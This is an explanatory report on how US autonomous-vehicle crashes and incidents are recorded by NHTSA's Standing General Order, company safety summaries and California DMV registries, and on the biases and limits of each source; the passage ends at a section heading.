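# Autonomous-vehicle incident data in the United States: federal crash reports, company safety summaries and state registries compared

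## What sources record autonomous-vehicle incidents?

An autonomous vehicle can drive without a person steering, braking or watching the road, at least in some places and conditions. The best-known examples in the United States are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The largest operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

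Three kinds of public source record autonomous-vehicle incidents in the United States: crash reports that a federal regulator requires, safety summaries that companies choose to publish, and records that states (chiefly California) keep on the companies they license. None is a complete list of incidents. The sources differ in what they count as an event and who records it, and people use them to answer questions their creators did not have in mind.

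### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that grades vehicles from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. The scale measures who does the driving, so it excludes systems that only warn the driver of a hazard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, uses the same levels in its crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). At Level 1 the car can steer or control its speed, but not both. At Level 2 it does both, but the human must pay attention the whole time. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 car needs no such human within its operational design domain,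 the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car would need no human anywhere.

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Level 3 and above are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task. Level 2 systems only assist the driver, even if the driver seems to have little to do. NHTSA classifies a system by what the finished version is meant to do, so a prototype robotaxi counts as having an ADS even with an employee ready at the wheel. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies misreported Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes, or the reverse, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where the agency publishes the data.

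### Crashes and other incidents

The federal order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes without reason and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi is involved because its braking contributed to the crash.

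"Incident" is a broader term than "crash" and covers many events with no impact. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. A stalled car can block a fire engine without hitting anything. A robotaxi that runs a stop sign on an empty street produces no crash report either, though the same fault may later cause a crash.

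### Three kinds of source

Companies file the federal reports under the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, software suppliers and fleet operators. They must report crashes above a set severity if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company that fails to file risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026), a research body that insurers fund, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects. It picks out crashes that need follow-up and can then demand more data, inspect vehicles or press for a recall.

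No law requires companies to publish safety summaries, and those that do decide which outcomes to count and what to compare them with. The main example is Waymo's online safety hub, which compares the company's crash rates with estimates for human drivers. Waymo says it shares this data voluntarily. Companies publish these summaries to persuade the public and regulators that their cars are safe. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but a company with a bad record can choose not to publish any.

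Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, and they must file reports to keep it. For years the state's registry consisted mainly of collision reports, filed on form OL 316, and yearly reports of disengagements, the moments in testing when the system or the test driver switched the automation off. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what permit holders must report under regulations that took effect on April 28, 2026: collisions, miles traveled and, depending on the permit, immobilizations, system failures and sudden braking. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it away. Before the new regulations, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Since July 1, 2026, police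 officers can also issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle, and the company must forward it to the DMV. The reports are meant to help the DMV supervise permit holders, whose operations it can restrict or stop.

A state's database of police crash reports is separate from its registry of autonomous-vehicle incidents, although people call both "state data". The police database covers every kind of vehicle, nearly all of them with human drivers, and a police officer writes each report instead of the company. According to the California Highway Patrol's *Crash Investigation Manual* (2025), police agencies must forward every report of a crash with an injury or death to the Highway Patrol, but forwarding reports of property damage alone is optional. Highway engineers use the data to find dangerous roads, and police use it to see which violations cause crashes. The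 only sign that a vehicle was automated is a note in a box for special conditions, where officers enter "Autonomous Vehicle" under the California Highway Patrol's *Instructions for Completing the CHP 555, Page 1, Traffic Crash Report* (2021). A robotaxi crash can therefore appear in the registry and the police database, in only one of them, or in neither. The police database is useful here mostly for estimating how often human drivers crash.

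### From the event to the public record

Suppose a van rolls into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Several things have to happen before the public can read about the crash, and errors can enter the record at each step.

A company can report a crash only if it learns of it. A robotaxi company usually does, because the car has many sensors and is in contact with its operator. For a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance, the maker may not learn of a crash until the owner complains, if the owner ever does. NHTSA counts a media report or a lawsuit as notice, even if the company has not verified it. The agency warns that a company that collects better data may have more reports simply because it knows of more crashes.

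The company then decides whether the crash meets the reporting threshold. If a passenger goes to hospital, it clearly does. If a van has only dented the bumper, the federal duty to report depends on whether the company estimates that the damage will exceed $1,000. This introduces selection bias. NHTSA set the current thresholds partly to filter out cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS car, so the public data undercount these crashes. Reports from before and after a threshold change are also not directly comparable. The latest federal change took effect on June 16, 2025, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily mean that crashes fell.

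The company writes the account of the crash. The other driver and the passenger have no say in it unless the company includes what they told it. The company's framing may therefore be biased. For example, "the van struck our stationary vehicle" and "our vehicle stopped abruptly and the van struck it" may describe the same crash. Missing information may affect more reports than biased framing does. The first report on a serious crash is due within five days, so it often omits details such as whether anyone was hurt. The company must report materially new information it receives, but it has no duty to seek it.

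The company may then ask NHTSA to withhold up to three items in the report as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. These items would best explain why the crash occurred. NHTSA can refuse a request, but it keeps the material private until it decides. This uneven disclosure creates a bias, because outsiders can study errors far more closely at companies that disclose these items than at companies that withhold them.

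In the last stage, publication, NHTSA posts the federal data monthly, largely as companies submitted them, and removes personal details such as the exact date. One crash can still appear more than once, through updates or because two companies filed, and the agency's matching codes sometimes fail. Counting rows therefore gives the wrong number of crashes. NHTSA's own charts also leave out reports that do not state which kind of automation was on. Voluntary summaries have publication bias at this stage, because the company chooses which measures to publish and when.

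The three kinds of source are mostly not independent. Waymo takes the crashes in its hub from its own federal filings, and California now asks for collision reports in the federal format. A crash that the company overlooks or misjudges can therefore be missing from all three, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. NHTSA also checks police reports, public complaints and the news for crashes that the company should have reported, because these come from outside the company.

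### Counts, miles and rates

Measuring how safe a fleet is requires a crash rate, which is the number of crashes (the numerator) divided by the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened (the exposure), usually in miles. Even a perfect list of crashes would provide only the numerator.

Crash totals can make a fleet look more dangerous than another with a higher crash rate. In an invented example, the Alder fleet has 40 crashes in a year over 20 million miles, or 2 per million miles. The Birch fleet has only 12 crashes, but it drives 3 million miles, so its rate is 4 per million miles.

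If Birch has poor instruments and learns of only 6 of its 12 crashes, its reported rate drops to 2 and the fleets look equally safe, even though Birch still crashes just as often. If Birch's records are perfect but it drives downtown at night while Alder keeps to wide suburban streets, the gap in rates is real but may come from the streets rather than the software. Dividing by miles corrects for how far each fleet drives, but not for missed crashes or different driving conditions.

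Deaths and serious injuries are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its data can show a difference in safety on these outcomes. Waymo has only recently reached that scale.

### Monitoring and evaluation

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the misuse of these data to confusing monitoring with evaluation. Monitoring means spotting events that should be investigated. Evaluation, as they use the term, means measuring whether one system is safer than another, or than a human driver. Data can be accurate and useful for monitoring but still unsuitable for evaluation. Reported crashes may be a poor measure of safety, the number of miles driven may be missing, the fleets may drive in different conditions, or the companies may record events unevenly. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", in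 which the analyst states the claim before using the data and shows that the outcome, miles, conditions and comparison group all fit it.

Their position paper presents no new crash data, so its argument depends on whether they describe the sources accurately. NHTSA agrees with their description of the federal reports almost word for word. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it is not currently a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency does not collect mileage or near misses under the order. NHTSA staff analyzed 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, and the presentation of that analysis (Espeland, 2026) included a notice that it made no safety claims.

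The two purposes also require different reporting systems. For early warning, a false alarm does little harm and a delay may lead to a death, so it makes sense to require reports of mere allegations within days. Some commenters asked NHTSA to have reports independently verified, but the agency refused, partly because checking would slow them down. Unverified and unevenly captured reports are a very poor basis for comparing fleets. Monitoring can also work without a crash rate. In October 2021, a test car operated by the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California. Investigators traced the crash to a rounding error that had made the automation shut itself off. The recall covered just three vehicles, too few for a meaningful crash rate.

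Crash reports gathered for monitoring can at least begin to serve as evaluation when they are combined with mileage, as Waymo's hub does with reports collected by NHTSA. Lin and colleagues accept this and rank such mileage-adjusted studies above raw counts, but they worry that the party with the best data usually has a stake in the results. They still want operators involved, since without the operators' mileage and logs there would often be nothing to analyze, but they ask for open methods and, where possible, replication by outsiders. How far outsiders can replicate the results depends a good deal on what each source contains.

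| Source | Compulsion | Coverage | Mileage | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports (SGO) | Federal order, with civil penalties | Crashes above a threshold, nationwide, for ADS and Level 2 | None | The company |
| Company safety summaries | None | Whatever the company selects | The company's own figure, if it gives one | The company |
| California's autonomous-vehicle registry | Condition of a state permit | Collisions and, since 2026, several kinds of non-crash incident, in California only | Test miles; since 2026 also miles in deployment | The company, except for police notices of violations |

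## What must companies report to the federal government?

The federal reports cover more companies and more places than any other public source on automated-vehicle crashes. Their contents depend on the wording of the Standing General Order, especially three definitions and a $1,000 damage threshold. NHTSA issued the current version, the Third Amended order, on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA invited comments on the order in spring 2026 and kept it unchanged. No fourth amendment had appeared by early December 2026.

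### A tool for finding defects

NHTSA issued the order under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. The Act lets NHTSA order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Driving automation falls under the Act because it counts as motor vehicle equipment, even when it is software.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made a fuller legal case for collecting crash reports than the current text does. It cited a 1977 appeals court ruling that the Act is meant to prevent injuries, not only to respond to them, and a 1975 ruling that misuse the manufacturer should have foreseen can reveal a defect. The 1975 ruling matters for Level 2 systems because drivers may come to rely on them too much.

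NHTSA's older "early warning" regulations did not give it the information it needed. They require manufacturers to report deaths and injuries every quarter, but only when someone alleges a defect. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a justification written for the White House budget office, states that these reports do not identify vehicles with driving automation. The reports also omit robotaxi operators that do not qualify as manufacturers.

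### Which companies must report

A company must comply with the order once NHTSA adds it to the order's service list and serves it with a copy. The agency served the original order on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current list of 106 includes carmakers such as Toyota and Tesla, robotaxi developers such as Waymo and Zoox, truck developers such as Aurora, chipmakers such as NVIDIA, and the transit operator Transdev.

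A supplier's duty to report covers any vehicle that contains its driving automation. Several companies can therefore be responsible for reporting the same crash, but since June 2025 one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Car owners, independent dealers and government bodies don't have to report, and a new developer doesn't have to until NHTSA adds it to the list of companies that must report.

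The list changes as companies come and go. Apple, the robotaxi company Cruise and the truck developer TuSimple were on the 2023 list but not the 2025 one, which added Wayve, Bot Auto and Stack AV. National totals for 2022 and 2026 therefore cover different sets of companies.

### Crash, notice and engagement

Companies must report a crash only if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States or its territories, so a collision inside a closed depot does not count.

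NHTSA wanted a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies would make fewer judgment calls, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Some commenters raised concerns about the wording, but NHTSA has kept it essentially unchanged since 2021.

A company has notice of a crash once it receives information about it, even if that information is unverified. The same rule applies to each fact that makes a crash serious, so an unverified claim that a passenger went to the hospital counts as notice that one did. The reporting deadline runs from notice rather than from the crash, so a report filed months after the crash can still be on time.

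The automation must also have been engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Since 2023, a failed attempt to switch the system on has counted as engagement, so a crash 10 seconds after such an attempt can still be reportable.

NHTSA says the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is wrong about whether the car is driving itself. The window also makes it harder for a company to avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its system shut off just before impact. But it also includes crashes that happened under human control. If a test driver takes over from a robotaxi and hits a parked car 20 seconds later, the crash belongs in the ADS data. Researchers studying how the software drives have to separate out such cases.

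### Five-day and monthly reports

Companies have five calendar days from notice to report a serious crash, and weekends do not extend the deadline. For both ADS and Level 2 vehicles, a crash is serious if it involves any of the following:

- a death;
- the transport of anyone to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployment.

For an ADS vehicle, a crash also counts if any vehicle has to be towed away. A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. The criteria apply to everyone and every vehicle in the crash, so if a robotaxi is undamaged but the other car's airbag inflates, the robotaxi company must report the crash within five days.

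Companies must report less serious crashes monthly, by the 15th of the month after they receive notice. Only ADS crashes with property damage qualify. A company must report such a crash if it reasonably expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less, it must still report the crash when the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The order sets no method for estimating the damage.

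Companies do not have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems. If a Level 2 car does $5,000 of damage to a parked van, the company need not report it as long as nobody goes to hospital and no airbag inflates. But a company must report a robotaxi that scrapes a post, even if the repair costs $200. Comparing raw totals for the two kinds of automation would therefore make little sense even if both had driven the same distance.

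Most of the ADS crashes that companies need not report are minor ones in which another vehicle did the striking. The exemption's wording covers more than the collisions with stationary cars that NHTSA meant to filter out. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the car behind taps its bumper, the crash is also exempt, provided the damage is small and the crash is not serious. A minor collision between two other vehicles is exempt too, even if the robotaxi caused it without touching either. An impact that leaves a passenger with a sore neck but damages nothing is exempt under both reporting tracks, unless the passenger goes to hospital or the crash is serious for another reason.

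NHTSA justifies the limits by arguing that minor "fender benders" are less likely to give it information it can act on, a conclusion it bases on thousands of reports since 2021. It accepts that a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to a crash, but relies on consumer complaints, the news and reports of more severe crashes to find these problems. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it works less well for a mild fault that shows up mainly as many trivial bumps.

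### Updates, penalties and expiry

After filing a five-day report, a company must file an update if it receives materially new information in any of nine fields, including whether the automation was engaged, the highest alleged severity, the vehicle's movement before the crash and the narrative. The update is due by the 15th of the following month and must be complete in itself. Companies do not have to update monthly reports. But if a company later receives a claim that someone went to hospital, the definition of notice suggests that a new five-day deadline begins.

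The daily civil penalties apply to missing, late, incomplete and untruthful reports, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to compel a response. The agency can still penalize failures to comply with earlier versions of the order.

The reporting duty lasts three years from the date of issue, and each of the last two amendments to the order restarted that period. The duty will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or completes its plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation. NHTSA also needs the White House budget office's approval to collect the information. The office last gave a three-year approval in March 2023, and NHTSA applied for another in May 2026.

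### What companies can keep confidential

Every field is public except the automation version, the operational design domain, the narrative and any field that contains personal details. NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will not keep the other crash details confidential, because similar information is already widely available from police forces and its own databases.

A company claims confidentiality by ticking a box beside the field. For the version and the operational design domain, this withholds the whole answer. In the narrative, the company must bracket the words it wants withheld, and NHTSA may publish the rest. The company must also email a supporting letter, a certificate and two copies of the report, one complete and one redacted. NHTSA's chief counsel then decides whether the claim is justified. The instructions call for narrow claims, but they do not prohibit bracketing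 an entire narrative.

The version field has also changed. In 2023 it covered the system's hardware and software versions. The 2025 order describes it as the name of the automation version, "such as a trade name or other designator". Even an unredacted entry may therefore give only a product name, and researchers could not tell from that whether two crashes involved the same software release.

### How the order changed from 2021 to 2025

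NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) on June 29, 2021. The first amendment, that August, replaced only the filing system. Both versions required companies to report a serious crash within one day and file an update on the tenth day. The one-day deadline applied even if their information was incomplete or unverified, according to *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a client advisory from the law firm Buchalter.

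The second amendment took effect on May 15, 2023. It gave companies five days to report crashes that counted as serious only because of an airbag deployment or a tow-away, and it added the definition of "engaged". Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, say the amendment responded to industry concerns and also put some existing practice in writing. The definition may therefore have had less effect on what companies reported than its wording suggests.

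| Event or rule | 2021 versions | From May 15, 2023 | From June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital transport | One day, update on day ten | One day, update on day ten | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | Involved: one day, update on day ten | Involved: one day, update on day ten | Struck: five days |
| Airbag deployment | One day, update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away, ADS | One day, update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
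| Tow-away, Level 2 | One day, update on day ten | Five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, no minimum damage | Monthly, no minimum damage | Monthly, with the $1,000 rule |
| Month with nothing to report | Report required | Report required | No report |
| Crash that another company has reported | Second report required | Second report usually required | Second report only if information differs materially |

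Before the third amendment, some people publicly speculated that the new administration would repeal the order. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure but made the reporting duties much lighter. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, the advocacy group Consumer Reports called the program vital but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

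Extending the reporting deadline from one day to five probably made little difference to NHTSA. The agency often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call every weekend. For anyone using the data, the changes to what companies must report matter much more than the new deadline.

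### Why the 2025 thresholds break the trend

Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), companies had to report every ADS crash on a public road, even if the damage was slight. From June 16, 2025, they could leave some of these crashes out, so a chart that spans that date combines counts made under two different reporting rules.

A hypothetical fleet has 100 crashes in the six months before the change and 100 in the six months after. In each period, its vehicles strike something in 40 crashes and are struck by another vehicle in 60, of which 30 are minor bumps causing less than $1,000 in damage. The company files 100 reports for the first period but only 70 for the second, because the minor bumps are no longer included. Crashes therefore appear to have fallen by 30%, and the share in which the automated vehicle struck something appears to have risen from 40% to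 57%. An analyst could conclude that the fleet had become safer overall but that its vehicles were more often the ones striking something, although its driving had not changed.

The 2023 order covered crashes that "involved" a vulnerable road user, including someone who allegedly influenced how a vehicle drove. Since June 2025, the person must have been struck for a crash to count on this basis. In 2024, if a robotaxi stopped for a pedestrian who had stepped into the road and the car behind bumped it, the robotaxi company had to report the crash within a day. Now the company includes the same crash in a monthly report if the damage exceeds $1,000, and otherwise doesn't have to report it. If the stopping car had Level 2 assistance instead, the crash would now have to be serious in some other way to be reported at all. A fall in pedestrian-related reports after June 2025 is therefore weak evidence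 that pedestrians are safer.

Deaths, hospital transports and airbag deployments were reportable both before and after the break, as were tow-aways in ADS crashes. Only the deadlines for reporting them changed, so analysts can compare the two periods using these outcomes alone, though this leaves far fewer crashes to study. Applying the new damage rule to the old reports is harder, because companies had no need to estimate whether damage would exceed $1,000 when the order set no minimum.

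NHTSA kept the 30-second window in 2026 partly because a large change might make it difficult to compare trends with those under earlier versions of the reporting rules. The damage threshold had already made such comparisons difficult for minor ADS crashes.

### How many reports NHTSA expects

NHTSA estimates that it will receive about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, including 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly ones. It also expects 3,704 reports on Level 2 crashes and 445 updates, for a total of 9,574.

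These figures are forecasts NHTSA made to estimate the paperwork burden, not crash counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in March, called the Level 2 figure a "high-end" estimate that included projections of wider use. By May, the agency considered the figure consistent with the reports it was receiving under the new rules.

The ADS forecast deserves more caution. NHTSA staff analyzed 1,493 ADS crashes from the order's first four years, or about 373 a year, and the forecast is more than 14 times as high. Rapid growth in driverless fleets could explain part of the difference, but NHTSA does not show how it calculated the forecast. The figure is useful for judging how much work the order creates, but it should not be used as the numerator of a crash rate.

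### Strengths of the federal reports

The order's great advantage is that it covers every listed company nationwide, including those that don't want to publish their crashes. An operator cannot avoid it by moving from California to Texas. All companies fill in the same form, and the penalties give them a reason to report crashes that make them look bad. Before 2021, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash reports, and those sources were inconsistent across manufacturers.

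The reports also arrive early enough for investigators to reach the evidence before it disappears. The agency says the Level 2 reports have informed many investigations, so it rejected a proposal in 2026 to drop Level 2 systems from the order.

### Missing mileage and unverified reports

The order does not require companies to report their mileage or number of vehicles. NHTSA says it left mileage out because collecting it would change the program's focus and add to its burden. The agency can request mileage when it investigates a particular company, but this does not help the public calculate crash rates from the published files.

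First reports often have gaps because a car can signal within seconds that an airbag has inflated, but not whether anyone was hurt. Updates could fill these gaps, but NHTSA expects them for only 4% of five-day ADS reports and 9% of Level 2 reports. The public is therefore likely to see only the company's first account of the great majority of serious crashes.

NHTSA expects to spend about 15 minutes reviewing each report in three-quarters of cases, and an average of two hours in the rest. That is enough time to decide which crashes need an investigation, but hardly enough to establish what happened in every crash.

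### The gap between fleets and private cars

A company's duty to report a crash depends on what it knows, and robotaxi operators know far more about their crashes than the makers of privately owned cars do. NHTSA assumes that ADS companies normally monitor all their crashes. A robotaxi company may still keep poor records, but it is unlikely to miss a serious crash altogether.

A Level 2 crash reaches the federal data only if the manufacturer learns that it happened and has some indication that the assistance was on within the 30-second window. Some cars cannot transmit information about a crash, and a car may not have recorded whether the assistance was on. If the owner complains about the crash without mentioning the assistance, and the car provides no data, the manufacturer may have no reason to file a report.

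Better equipment for detecting crashes can therefore make a carmaker look less safe. Suppose two carmakers each have 50 serious Level 2 crashes in a year. One receives automatic data from every car and reports all 50. The other relies on customer complaints, learns of 15 and reports those. Both have complied with the order, but the first appears to have more than three times as many crashes.

A carmaker that relies on complaints may not learn of a March crash until June, so the latest months of Level 2 data are likely to show fewer crashes than they will once all the reports arrive. NHTSA warns against treating the data as statistically representative of all crashes. This warning matters most for Level 2 systems, because a difference between two manufacturers may reflect their vehicles' data connections more than their safety.

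## What do state registries add, and where do they stop?

California began collecting crash reports from autonomous-vehicle companies in September 2014, almost seven years before the federal order, so its archive covers testing that is missing from the federal data. The state has also collected data that NHTSA does not, such as test mileage and failures that end without a crash. The California DMV rewrote its reporting rules in April 2026, which means the archive and the new reports should be treated separately.

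### The OL 316 form

The old rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, gave a company ten days after a collision to file form OL 316 with the DMV. Companies had to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, even a scratched mirror. The rule covered any vehicle "in any manner involved" in a collision, whether or not the automation was on, so the archive can include crashes in which a test driver was driving.

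*Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-page form. The first page covers the company, the vehicle and the time and place of the crash, with a diagram for marking damage. The second has details of the other party and the company's account of what happened. The third consists of checkboxes for the weather, the light, the road surface, the type of collision and how each vehicle was moving.

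A company representative certifies the form under penalty of perjury, which makes false statements risky but does little to prevent one-sided ones. The company may attach a police report if one exists, but the form is still the company's own account rather than an investigator's.

The DMV posted the forms online with their narratives, so researchers could sometimes read an account that the company had withheld from the federal file.

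### Test vehicles and deployed vehicles

A company needs a testing permit to try out its vehicles in California and a deployment permit to charge passengers for rides. Until April 2026, companies had to file OL 316 only for vehicles operating under a testing permit, so they did not have to file it for robotaxis carrying paying passengers.

The DMV received crash data on deployed vehicles even though companies didn't have to report it, according to the California State Assembly. The DMV's archive may therefore mix mandatory and voluntary reports, and outsiders can't tell how complete the voluntary ones are. A fleet that moved from testing to deployment could have fewer state reports without having fewer crashes.

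The totals suggest many crashes are missing from the DMV's records. The DMV's website held 970 forms in April 2026, going back to 2014. The Assembly counts 1,352 crashes in California in the federal data, which start in 2021. Duplicate federal reports may explain some of the difference, and the federal count runs about two months later, but missing reports on deployed vehicles are a likely cause too.

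The state's mileage figures had the same gap, because companies reported only their test miles. These came to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). That was less than half the previous year's total. The total rose to more than 9 million the following year (California DMV, 2026). These swings are a poor guide to how much automated driving took place in California. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together reported roughly 23 million test miles over about the same period, so most of Waymo's driving must have been outside the test reports.

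Dividing the number of OL 316 forms by test miles would give a misleading crash rate. The forms may include crashes of deployed vehicles, but test miles exclude all miles driven by those vehicles, so the rate could be much too high.

### A study of 970 forms

Alam and colleagues downloaded all 970 forms on April 4, 2026, a few weeks before the new rules took effect. The forms with readable dates run from October 2014 to March 2026, nearly the whole period of OL 316's use.

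Earlier researchers mostly coded these forms by hand. This team used GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI language model, through the ChatGPT website. For each form, they opened a new chat, entered the same instructions and uploaded the form with a list of 25 questions. The model had to treat the autonomous vehicle as Vehicle 1, answer each question from a specified part of the form and enter "NA" if it was less than 50% confident. For a few details, such as the speed limit and the number of lanes, it searched the web instead. The team's software then sorted the answers into standard categories and assigned each crash to a class using fixed rules.

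| Crash class | Forms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped autonomous vehicle hit from behind | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Side conflict at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16.1% |
| Parked vehicle or curbside conflict | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
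| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

The first class is narrower than "rear-end crash" because it only includes crashes in which the autonomous vehicle had stopped. The Assembly cites another study, which found that 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. The different definitions probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, which also cover different years.

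The forms are much better at showing what kind of crash occurred than how it unfolded. The autonomous vehicle's speed was missing from 75.6% of them and its lane from 76.5%, while the other party's speed was missing from 87.9% and its lane from 78.0%. An autonomous vehicle measures its own speed continuously, so the company would normally have known it but evidently did not have to report it. Without speeds, a reader often can't tell whether a robotaxi had been waiting at a red light or had just braked hard in front of a van. California's switch to the federal format should help, because the federal form has a field for speed before the crash.

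Three companies filed 83% of the archive's 968 forms with a recoverable company name: Waymo filed 424, Cruise 239 and Zoox 142. Findings about "autonomous vehicles in California" therefore mostly describe three robotaxi fleets, and Cruise no longer operates one. The company names also need cleaning, because Cruise appears as both "Cruise LLC" and "GM Cruise LLC", and sorting by name would split its record almost in half.

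The study's language model attributed responsibility to the other road user in 82.9% of cases and to the autonomous vehicle in 14.0%. These classifications add no independent evidence of fault, because each was based on an account written by the company involved in the crash. Alam and colleagues caution that the figures show blame as reported, not who actually caused the crash.

The software also flagged 686 forms (70.7%) because their details about how the vehicles were moving were inconsistent. The team put three-quarters of the flagged cases under a label that covers both conflicts within the report and errors by their own software. They had no hand-coded forms to check the results against, so the study does not establish how many of the flagged reports actually contradicted themselves. The crash classes were not checked this way either, though such broad categories should be less sensitive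 to extraction errors than the details of movement are.

### Disengagement reports

California's other long-running record covered disengagements. The old rules defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each year, companies testing in the state reported their disengagements, the circumstances, and the miles they had driven in autonomous mode. Miles per disengagement was a tempting way to rank the companies.

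Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the figures in this way to criticize Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. In 2025, Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. The year before, it recorded 103 in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044. The totals don't show whether the software became worse, Nuro moved its tests to busier streets, or it told its drivers to take over sooner.

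Comparisons between companies are even less reliable because, as The Robot Report points out, each company decides what counts as a disengagement. The definition appears to cover only failures and urgent takeovers, yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". One company could report every takeover and another only the urgent ones, and both could defend their reading. A ranking would favor the second company. It would also favor a company whose test drivers waited longer before stepping in, which a safety measure should not encourage.

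The DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, commenters had asked for the change, arguing that companies would otherwise spend effort reporting routine events unrelated to safety. The California Legislature's *AB3061*, a 2024 bill, would instead have extended disengagement reports to deployed vehicles and required reports of traffic violations and assaults on passengers, but it did not become law.

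### What companies must report under the 2026 rules

The California DMV's new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, though some duties started later. The rules set separate duties for test vehicles and for vehicles in regular use, with the latter in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment.

| Report | Test vehicles | Deployed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | On federal deadlines, from April 28, 2026 | On federal deadlines, from April 28, 2026 |
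| System failures | Monthly, for vehicles with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 vehicles |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless vehicles | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 vehicles |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No routine report |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours of receipt, from July 1, 2026 | Within 72 hours of receipt, from July 1, 2026 |

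The monthly duties began on August 26, 2026, which was 120 days after the rules took effect. The quarterly duties began with the third quarter of 2026. Companies must also tell the DMV when they have nothing to report, which helps distinguish a month with no reportable events from a missing file.

The mileage reports fix the most serious flaw in the old system. Deployed fleets now have to report their miles as well as their crashes, so the state will be able to calculate their crash rates. Companies must break the miles down by vehicle, except for privately owned cars, but not by type of road or time of day, so the rates will still combine easy and hard driving.

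### Collision reports become both wider and narrower

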